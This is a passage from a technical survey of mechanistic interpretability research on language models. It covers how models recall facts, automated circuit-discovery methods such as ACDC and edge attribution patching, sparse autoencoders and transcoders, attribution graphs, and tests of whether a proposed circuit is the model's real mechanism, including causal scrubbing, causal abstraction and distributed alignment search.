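The direction of this process may help explain why models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", a failure called the reversal curse. Enrichment starts from A, and heads then extract B from A's vector. Training that strengthens these steps need not teach the model to retrieve A from B. Chughtai and colleagues describe their evidence for this explanation as indirect, but the explanation fits the one-way edits that ROME produced.

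### An attempt to explain the lookup

None of this work explained how MLP blocks turn a name into facts. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this neuron by neuron in a series of posts called *Fact Finding*. They chose the narrow task of naming the sport played by each of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players, all of whose sports Pythia 2.8B identified correctly.

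A name usually has to be looked up as a whole. "Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many people, so the model must respond to the combination. The team at Google DeepMind first reduced the circuit for this to three steps:

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the parts of the name together at its last token.
2. The MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6 convert them into a vector that encodes the athlete's sport.
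3. A few attention heads, above all head 16.20, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

To simplify the third step, they multiplied head 16.20's OV matrix by the output weights for the three sports. Applied directly to the vector at the athlete's name, the resulting linear classifier was right for 98% of the athletes. So for this relation, the weights of a single head contain a linear map of the kind that Hernandez and colleagues estimated. The text before the name made little difference, which supports the idea that the model looks up the sport whether or not the prompt requires it.

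The researchers also removed all attention from layer 2 onwards. The simplified model still reached 94% accuracy with enough MLP layers included, and 85% with only those up to layer 6. The full model scores 100% because the researchers had kept only athletes it got right. They still had to explain how the five remaining MLP blocks, each with about 10,000 neurons, store the table of names and sports.

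The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons recognise combinations of names in a single step. For example, a neuron could receive an input of 1 from "Michael" and 1 from "Jordan" and activate only when the total exceeds 1.5. It would respond to Michael Jordan but not to Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. If such a neuron were the first to combine the names, its input would be a sum, and changing "Keith" to "Michael" would add the same amount whatever the surname. Nanda and colleagues found that the neurons feeding the sport classifier already received inputs that depended on the combination. Earlier neurons must have partly combined the names, and cutting the connections between layers broke the lookup.

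That suggested a second hypothesis, which Nanda and colleagues called hash and lookup. The first few blocks would turn each name into an arbitrary code, much as a computer program hashes a key, and later blocks would map the codes to sports. An arbitrary code carries no readable information about the sport, so a linear probe should do no better than chance until the lookup begins. But the probe's accuracy rose steadily through layers 2 to 4, where the hashing was supposed to happen, which rules out a clean division between the two steps. The researchers still thought a weaker version might be partly true, but could neither confirm it nor rule it out.

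After six or seven months of full-time work, the researchers had not explained the lookup. Their main explanation is that there may be little to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball gives almost no help in working out that George Brett plays baseball, so the model has to memorise each case. A memorised table doesn't need the meaningful intermediate steps that a rule-following circuit should have, such as detecting a repeated name in the IOI task. Training can spread the table over thousands of neurons that each take part in many unrelated lookups, which is an example of superposition. Small networks trained to memorise random labels were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers knew everything those networks had to learn.

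"Fact Finding" (2023) failed to explain how five early MLP blocks compute the vectors for names of several tokens. It recommended treating these blocks like the table of token embeddings and studying only what the vectors represent and how later layers use them. This is a reasonable way to study the later stages of recall, though it leaves the earlier computation unexplained. The failure does not prove that no explanation exists, because the five blocks had about 50,000 neurons, and 1,500 facts from one relation leave many possible accounts of what those neurons do.

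### When the prompt contradicts memory

In all these experiments, the answer could come only from the model's memory, but a prompt can also contradict what the model learned in training. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence again. The true answer was the model's top prediction only 2% of the time. But when they applied the linear map for the relation to the vector at the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first in 54% of cases. The model had often retrieved the right fact and then repeated the false answer from the prompt.

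Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that determine whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory when the two conflict. Their prompts stated, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for Poland's capital. They paired each of 248 countries with the other capitals, for 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4b answered from the prompt in 26% of cases and from memory in 43%. Models answered from memory more often when the country was common in the training data, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones.

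They then measured how much each of the model's 384 heads favoured "Warsaw" over "London" or the reverse. From the strongest candidates, they chose one memory head (15.7) and one in-context head. They multiplied each chosen head's value vectors by a constant α, which they tuned on 200 examples. Setting α to 1 leaves a head unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes it.

Reversing the memory head, with α at −0.7, raised answers from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and cut answers from memory from 43% to 4%. No other change had nearly as much effect. Strengthening the memory head raised answers from memory only to 50%, perhaps because attention can't supply a fact that the MLP blocks haven't retrieved. Strengthening the in-context head moved answers towards the prompt.

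The large effect overstates the head's normal role because a negative α does more than switch the head off. It makes the head lower the logit of "Warsaw" by 70% of the amount it used to add. Yu and colleagues examined the head's weights and found that it mostly promotes words to do with geography. On CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts, the same scaling reduced both answers from memory and answers from the prompt, and increased answers that were neither. Head 15.7 is therefore not a general switch between memory and context. It looks more like one of the subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues described, which supply a particular kind of fact.

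Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied the same conflict as a contest between recalling a fact and repeating a false statement from the prompt. They followed the logits of both answers through the model and found that changing the attention paid to certain positions could strengthen either mechanism. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, including that attention plays the dominant role and that some heads specialise in one side of the conflict. They found much less specialisation among heads in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, so scaling one or two heads may be a poor way to control such conflicts in other models.

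## Automatic search, first over heads and then over learned features, 2023 to 2025

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, using the result of each patching experiment to choose the next one. This is slow even in a small model. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, but about 32,000 connections between them, counting a head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs. Testing one connection exactly requires another run of the model. A larger model has more connections, and each run takes more compute.

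Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the usual procedure for finding a circuit as three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour does not need. Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

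### Removing connections one at a time

ACDC starts with the whole model and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it goes through the incoming connections one by one:

1. Replace what the connection carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how far the model's predictions move.
3. If they move by less than a threshold τ, leave the connection corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.

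The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If G is the full model and H is what remains of it so far, then

D(G, H) = sum over tokens t of P_G(t) × ln(P_G(t) / P_H(t))

This is zero when both give every token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions separate. ACDC removes a connection if

D(G, H without the connection) − D(G, H) < τ

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tasks for which other researchers had already published circuits. In the Greater-Than task, the prompt is a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and GPT-2 small assigns higher probability to endings that make the second year later than 1517. ACDC kept 68 connections, all in the published circuit. On IOI, a run that treated each head as a single unit took eight minutes on one GPU and kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. Runs that kept more than a tenth of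 the model's connections sometimes took several hours.

The results depended heavily on the measure used in the search. Search methods can be scored by the area under a curve that compares correct finds with false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On Greater-Than, ACDC scored 0.85 with KL divergence but 0.46 with the task's own measure, the difference in probability between right and wrong years.

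ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers, the heads that lower the score of the right answer. If the goal is to keep the logit difference high, cutting such a head looks like an improvement. When using KL divergence instead, ACDC found these heads only at a very low threshold. At that threshold, it kept 443 connections, including some to heads outside the published circuit.

Backup heads can also make ACDC's circuits incomplete. When either of two heads can supply the answer, corrupting the first does no harm, so ACDC removes it. The second then has no substitute, so ACDC keeps it. The final circuit contains only one of the two heads, and the order of testing determines which. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed the result in one of their tasks.

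### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda had proposed, avoids running the model once per connection. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output measure changes as each activation changes. The backward pass, the same calculation that developers use in training, produces these slopes for every activation at once. The estimated effect of a patch is then

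(corrupted activation − clean activation) · (slope of the measure at the clean activation)

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to connections and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). It takes one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass, however many connections the model has. Researchers then rank the connections by the size of their estimated effects and keep the top ones.

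The estimate assumes that the measure changes linearly between the clean and corrupted activations, which can fail. Suppose an activation adds 2 to the logit difference for every unit up to 2, and further increases add nothing. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching it lowers the logit difference by 4. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, and a search would discard a connection that has a large effect.

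The estimate can also be too high. If the same activation is 1 on the clean prompt and 4 on the corrupted one, the true change is +2, but the estimate is (4 − 1) × 2 = +6. Syed and colleagues found that their most inflated estimates came from curves that flatten in this way.

Attribution patching fails completely when the metric is KL divergence from the clean model. The clean model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the slope there is zero for every activation and every connection gets a score of zero.

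In a small model that completes documentation for Python functions, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance in the exact effects measured by patching. EAP still recovered published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. A search needs to rank the important connections above the rest, which it can do even with poor estimates of the size of their effects. Running ACDC on the connections EAP had kept improved the result further.

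### Averaging the slope

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed the flat-slope problem by measuring the slope at several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows from integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each part of an input matters. If s and s′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, they run the model on m blends of the two:

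blend k = s′ + (k/m) × (s − s′), for k = 1 to m

The score of a connection from u to v is

(corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (average slope of the measure at v's input over the m blends)

In the invented case, suppose the activation rises in equal steps over five blends: 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slopes are 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0, which average 1.2. The score is (0 − 3) × 1.2 = −3.6, close to the true change of −4. With five blends, which Hanna and colleagues also used, EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP but still needs far fewer runs than exact patching.

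One of the six tasks Hanna and colleagues tested was subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, with 2,000 sentences of varied structure. They ran each circuit with everything outside it corrupted and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. The circuits EAP found preserved none of this preference until they had 1,000 connections. EAP had not given a high score to the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which the model needs for the task. Many of the heads EAP selected therefore had no uncorrupted input, and the researchers removed them as useless. At 100 and 200 connections, this left no circuit. EAP-IG ranked the missing connection highly and avoided this failure. EAP did not fail this badly in two larger models, though the researchers did not test the smallest circuits there.

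EAP-IG also did better on a simple factual task, completing prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of" with the country's name. At every size, its circuits were more faithful than EAP's by at least 0.2, on a scale where 1 matches the full model. But on IOI, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when the researchers used the logit difference, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

These results cast doubt on Syed and colleagues' method of scoring EAP by its overlap with published circuits. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the published IOI circuit had a faithfulness of zero. A circuit can have nearly all the right components and still fail because it lacks one essential connection.

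They also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. The circuit for naming a country from its capital worked for naming a capital from its country, and vice versa. This need not conflict with the reversal curse, because GPT-2 small had probably seen these facts in both directions during training, so it could have learned both and used similar components to retrieve them.

### Comparing the methods

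Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compared search methods on the same tasks and models. The tasks were IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. Subject-verb agreement was not among them. The benchmark scores a method at many circuit sizes, so that researchers can't choose the size that suits it best. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, then

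distance from the model = integral from k = 0 to 1 of |1 − f(k)|

A score of zero is best. A circuit that outperforms the full model also loses points, since it has probably left out components that work against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues estimated the integral from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. The table gives some of the scores, with a dash where a method needed too much computation to run.

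| Method | Cost | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random connections | none | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | one run per connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| EAP | two runs, one backward pass | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | about 5 times EAP | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | about 5 times EAP for every layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
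| Learned mask | training, with high memory use | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |

EAP-IG with blended embeddings did best on average. The learned mask, which uses gradient descent to choose many connections together, was competitive when it fit in memory. Methods that chose whole components instead of connections did much worse, partly because the benchmark counts a component as including all its outgoing connections. The comparison did not include ACDC.

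Exact patching did surprisingly poorly on Qwen, given that the other methods are designed to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it takes so much compute. It also tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of corrupting thousands together. EAP and EAP-IG share this weakness.

To check the methods against a known answer, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform IOI using a circuit they had specified. On the same scale from guessing to perfect, the slower version of EAP-IG scored 0.81, EAP 0.73, the faster version of EAP-IG 0.71 and exact patching only 0.28. The ranking changes with the test, and later work raised doubts about faithfulness scores themselves. To improve the estimates, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, and RelP changes the rules for passing slopes back through the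 model.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A faster search finds the components of a circuit, but researchers still have to work out what each one does. Heads and neurons often have no single role. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in the small model Pythia-70M that seems to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to words in sentences with capital letters or numbers. Researchers who knew that this neuron matters for some task would still know little about how the model performs it.

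The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. A vector with two entries has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, measuring the vector along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring negative values recovers the right concept. If the first two are present together, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts look half as strong as they are. This works best, therefore, when few concepts are present at a time. Vectors with hundreds of entries have room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. No single entry then stands for one concept, so a neuron that reads or writes the vector can take part in representing many.

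A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to recover such directions. It takes an activation vector x from the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few features out of a large set:

f = ReLU(W_E · (x − b_D) + b_E)

x̂ = W_D · f + b_D

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of f says how active one feature is, and the matching column of W_D is that feature's direction. Marks and colleagues trained their SAEs to minimise

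loss = ‖x̂ − x‖₂ + λ × (sum of the entries of f), with λ = 0.1

The first term rewards an accurate copy of x. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero. Without it, the network could copy x using many features at once, and they would be no easier to interpret than neurons. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the SAE should find. They label a feature afterwards by looking at the text that activates it and the tokens it makes more likely.

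Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as the vectors had entries. They covered the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M. The copies were imperfect and missed 1% to 15% of the variance. The researchers kept the missing part as an extra node, the error term:

x = active features + constant + error

With the error term included, the features sum exactly to the original activation, so the researchers could treat them as parts of the model and search over them. They scored each feature with integrated gradients, blending activations over ten steps.

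### Agreement circuits made of features

Their test case was subject-verb agreement in four structures, with sentences adapted from the data of Finlayson and colleagues. In two, the verb came right after its subject, either in a simple sentence ("The parents") or inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"). In the other two, a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") or a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") separated the subject from the verb.

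Feature circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. The comparison favours features, though, because an error term counts as one node but contains a whole vector. Performance fell severely when Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the residual stream, and less when they removed those from the attention and MLP outputs. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards, since the early layers respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

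Raters found the features easier to interpret than neurons, scoring features in an agreement circuit 62 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for neurons chosen in the same way. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have given different ratings.

Marks and colleagues examined the circuit for agreement across a relative clause in detail. They labelled its features and described two routes from the subject to the verb:

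- Features at the subject detect whether it is singular or plural, and later features promote verbs of the same number.
- Other features detect the start of the relative clause. At the clause's last word, attention brings in the subject's number, and features there promote the matching verb form.

The circuit for prepositional phrases shares more than 85% of its features with this one, including many that respond to the start of either kind of phrase. So Pythia-70M seems to handle the two structures in nearly the same way. The circuits for adjacent subjects and verbs overlap less with these, as Finlayson and colleagues had found for neurons, but they use many of the same features to detect the noun's number and promote the verb. The main difference is that the model doesn't have to carry the number past other words. This fits the suspicion that the two patterns in the neuron study came partly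 from the distance between subject and verb.

To keep the number of features manageable, Marks and colleagues used a high threshold, which left a labelled circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of only 0.21. About four fifths of the model's preference for the right verb therefore depended on nodes outside the circuit. Because their SAEs described the attention output of a whole layer, the circuit also doesn't identify the heads that carry the subject's number or explain why they attend to the subject instead of the attractor.

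In a separate experiment, Marks and colleagues tested whether their feature labels were good enough to guide changes to a model. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which gender always predicted profession. The classifier learned to rely on gender and was only 61.9% accurate on balanced data. A person then read the labels of the features it used and removed those that seemed to concern gender, which raised accuracy to 88.5%. Removing neurons instead raised accuracy to only 75.5%, even though the researchers used balanced data to choose which neurons to remove.

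Features did less well in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which also tested methods for finding where a model stores a particular piece of information. An SAE can provide readable features without isolating the information a researcher is looking for. One target was the position of the right answer among the four options in multiple-choice science questions. The researchers swapped the part of an activation thought to store this position between two prompts and checked whether the output changed as predicted. At the best layer of Gemma-2 2B, it did so 80% of the time when they chose ordinary vector entries and 70% when they chose SAE features. A method that learned directions specifically for this variable reached 88%.

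### Replacing the MLP blocks

SAE features describe the activations at different points in a model, but the MLP blocks between them are still hard to interpret. How one feature affects a later one depends on thousands of neurons whose nonlinear responses vary with the input. A transcoder avoids this problem because it is trained to produce the same output as the MLP block from the same input, using a small number of active features.

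Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder. A feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

features at layer ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc at ℓ · residual stream at ℓ)

imitated output at layer ℓ = sum over layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec from ℓ′ to ℓ · (features at ℓ′)

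JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The team at Anthropic trained the transcoder to minimise

loss = sum over layers of ‖imitated output − real output‖² + λ × sum over features of tanh(c × ‖w_i‖ × a_i)

Here a_i is the activity of feature i, w_i contains all its output weights, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so once a feature is strongly active, further activity adds very little to the penalty, which depends mostly on how many features are active.

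They trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. In the research model, 88 features were active per token on average, and the reconstruction error was about 11.5%. In Haiku, the average was 235 and the error was about 21.7%.

Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder produces a replacement model. For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. The match isn't closer partly because small errors in early layers can grow in later ones.

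### Building and testing an attribution graph

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added error terms to the replacement model, equal to the difference between the real and imitated MLP outputs. They also fixed the attention weights and layer normalisation scaling factors at their values for the prompt. These corrections force the output to match the original model's exactly on that prompt, so the match doesn't show that the two models work in the same way.

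With the attention weights fixed, every direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

edge from s to t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

The nodes of an attribution graph are the features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of edges.

The next step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute size of every edge and divide it so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

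B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. They then group related features by hand, because automatic grouping did not work well enough.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by steering that model. They changed the activity of a group of features, often to the opposite of its normal value, and checked whether later features and the output responded as the graph predicted. Across many pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation in the original model. But reversing a feature pushes against its normal effect, so the steering experiments test the direction of an effect better than its normal size. The researchers also chose the range of layers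 where each intervention reduced the output most.

One of their examples was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completed with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The graph had two main routes. In one, features for "plays" and "sport" promoted basketball, football and other sports. In the other, features for Michael Jordan promoted basketball and lowered the logit of football. Suppressing either group of features strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other group, which supports the idea that the two groups work in parallel. This agrees with the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues.

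The graph also contains a feature in layer 1 that already recognises the full name. Nanda and colleagues could not explain this step using neurons, and the transcoder doesn't fully explain it either. At the token "Jordan", Ameisen and colleagues found a complex mixture of features, including one that responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. A transcoder feature can stand in for a computation spread over many neurons without showing how those neurons carry it out.

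### Two steps to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". A model could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or it could first retrieve the state and then its capital. The graph mostly followed the second route:

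1. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals.
3. Both groups activated features that promote "Austin".

Besides the two-step route, the model had a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin. To test the middle step, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than an edit that optimises for a chosen answer, as ROME does, because the researchers supplied only the state and the model still had to produce its capital. The test shows that the later steps can use the state features, but not how much of the normal answer depends on them.

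The companion paper also studied what determines whether the model answers a question. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers basketball, but for the invented name Michael Batkin it replies that it doesn't know. The graphs suggest that refusal is the default. A group of features that promote refusal is active in conversations with a user, and features for known entities suppress this group when the name is familiar. When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Michael Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

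This adds a step to the earlier accounts of recall, which covered only prompts that the model completed with a fact. A name can activate facts and, separately, a signal that the name is familiar. If the name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact, the signal may still suppress the refusal, and the model then produces a made-up answer. Lindsey and colleagues propose that this causes some false answers.

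### What the graphs leave out

Fixing the attention weights leaves a large part of the computation out of the graph. The graph shows information moving from one position to another, but not why a head attended to the position it came from. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, the model has to form an acronym from a title that begins with "National", and the graph gives this word almost no influence. They suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where heads attend. The graph would also omit the central step of the IOI circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John". For subject-verb agreement, a graph could show that the plural came from "keys" but not why the head attended to "keys" rather than "cabinet".

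A cross-layer transcoder can also simplify the order of events. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder at each layer found a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1, which made the graph much easier to read. In the per-layer version, however, Copenhagen and Denmark features also strengthened each other from layer to layer. If the real model does this, the simpler graph is wrong about how the model arrives at the country. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the corrected replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged further with each layer.

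Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come mostly from these successes, so they show what the method can reveal when it works but are weaker evidence of how the model handles a typical prompt.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) introduced a public library for making attribution graphs, which let other researchers try the method on models with downloadable weights. Some later questioned whether they needed transcoders, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced the steps from city to state to capital using ordinary neurons.

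## Tests of whether a circuit is the mechanism, 2022 to 2024

Automatic search gives researchers more candidate circuits, but each one still needs testing. The faithfulness test that Wang and colleagues ran on the IOI circuit checks whether a set of heads is enough to produce the answer, but not whether the explanation of what each head does is correct. Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction also test the explanation.

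### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing* describes how to test an explanation of a network by experiment. The researcher writes the explanation as a small program and matches each step to a part of the network. If the explanation is right, two inputs that give a step the same value should be interchangeable at the matching part of the network. Anything the program leaves out should not matter, so its activation can come from any input. The researcher makes all these swaps together, choosing the replacement inputs at random, and checks whether the network still performs as well.

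The paper illustrates this with a network that takes in three numbers. The hypothesis is that activation A encodes whether the first number is greater than 3, B encodes whether the second is, and D combines A and B to encode whether at least one of the two numbers is. An input that starts with 5 can therefore take its value of A from an input that starts with 8, since both numbers are greater than 3. The hypothesis doesn't involve the third number or another activation, C, so both can come from any input.

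Suppose that the network actually adds the first two numbers and answers "true" if the sum is greater than 6. Here are three invented inputs, without the third number:

| Input | Hypothesis: either number above 3 | Network: sum above 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 3 | true | 7, true |
| 8, 0 | true | 8, true |
| 1, 2 | false | 3, false |

The hypothesis gives the right answer every time, so comparing outputs can't refute it, but scrubbing the first input can. Two inputs have a first number above 3, so A may carry 4 or 8. No second number is above 3, so B may carry 3, 0 or 2. The network answers "false" for two of the six combinations, 4 + 0 and 4 + 2, because their sums don't exceed 6. A third of the scrubbed runs are therefore wrong, which shows that the network uses more about the two numbers than whether they exceed 3.

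Passing the test is weaker evidence. A very broad hypothesis, such as that the network as a whole works out the answer, permits few swaps and passes easily, and so does one with too much detail. If the network used only whether the first number exceeds 3, the hypothesis that A encodes the exact number would still pass, because it permits swaps only between inputs with the same first number. Causal scrubbing can reveal that an explanation omits information the network needs, but not that it includes information the network ignores.

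Variengien, who had worked on the IOI study, later ran causal scrubbing on that circuit and got a worse result than the published 87%. He thought two differences between the tests were the likely reasons. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones from random prompts, which does more damage here than replacing them with averages. It also keeps only particular paths between heads, while the original test kept whole heads with all their connections.

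### Causal abstraction

The swaps in causal scrubbing should leave the network's performance unchanged. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) and later papers, also uses swaps that should change the answer. The researcher again proposes an algorithm and matches its variables to parts of the network. An interchange intervention then takes two inputs, a base and a source:

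1. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it has on the source.
2. Run the network on the base, but give the matching part the activation it has on the source.
3. Compare the two outputs.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the outputs match for every pair of base and source inputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) states this condition formally. In practice, researchers report the percentage of matches, called interchange intervention accuracy.

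In the invented example, one intervention uses (1, 2) as the base and (4, 3) as the source, and swaps A. The algorithm now has a first number above 3 and outputs "true", but the network adds 4 and 2 and outputs "false". The outputs match for seven of the nine choices of base and source, an interchange accuracy of 78%. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) works through a similar case, in which a network performs its task perfectly but fails some interchange interventions.

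A failed test could mean only that researchers had looked in the wrong part of the network, because they had to guess which part to match to each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation. One response was to train networks to have a chosen causal structure, but that doesn't explain existing models.

### Learning which directions to swap

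Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns where to intervene. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so swapping whole neurons can miss it. DAS first multiplies the activation vector h by a rotation matrix R, which gives the same vector in new coordinates:

z = R · h

It then replaces the first k entries of z on the base with those from the source and rotates the result back with Rᵀ. If k is 1 and v is the first row of R, a vector of length 1, the whole operation is

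new h = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) × v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) replaces an activation's component along a direction v with the component from a run on another input, leaving all perpendicular components unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation R that defines v, with the network's weights fixed, so that the network's outputs after the swap match the hypothesized algorithm's as closely as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis.

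Using distributed alignment search (DAS), Geiger and colleagues found that a simple network solved a nested equality task (judging whether two comparisons give the same result) with exactly the steps a person might write down. The network represented the intermediate results in directions that span multiple neurons. The original method requires a manual search for the number of dimensions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that search with a learned boundary. It examined how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task and reached an interchange accuracy of about 85%.

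DAS chooses a direction because swapping it produces the desired output. The swap may therefore work through something the model doesn't normally use, which is also a concern with ROME's optimised edits.

### A direction that works without being used

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 on the source prompt and −1 on the base prompt, but its output weights are zero, so it can't affect the answer. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. The activations are therefore

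h_source = (1, 0) and h_base = (−1, 0)

Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Patching either neuron alone changes nothing, and neither does patching both. Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The source extends 1/√2 along it and the base −1/√2, a difference of √2, so

new h = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

Patching along the diagonal activates the dormant neuron, which was inactive on both prompts, and this changes the answer. The patch uses the difference in the disconnected neuron's activation between the prompts, but affects the answer only through the dormant neuron. A researcher who saw only the changed answer might conclude that the model stores the relevant information along the diagonal.

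MLP blocks can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a vector with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP block in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the IOI circuit. They used DAS to find one direction for the repeated name's position in this block's neuron activity, and another in the residual stream after the layer. The table shows the average percentage by which patching reduced the logit difference. A reduction of 100% means the two names have equal logits.

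| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP block, most of the patch's effect depended on activity that can't normally reach the output. In the residual stream, the disconnected part of a direction was defined as the part that the three name movers don't read, and removing it made little difference. After the MLP block's weights were replaced with random ones, its neurons still contained a direction that was even more effective. This is strong evidence that a successful patch there need not reflect anything the model learned.

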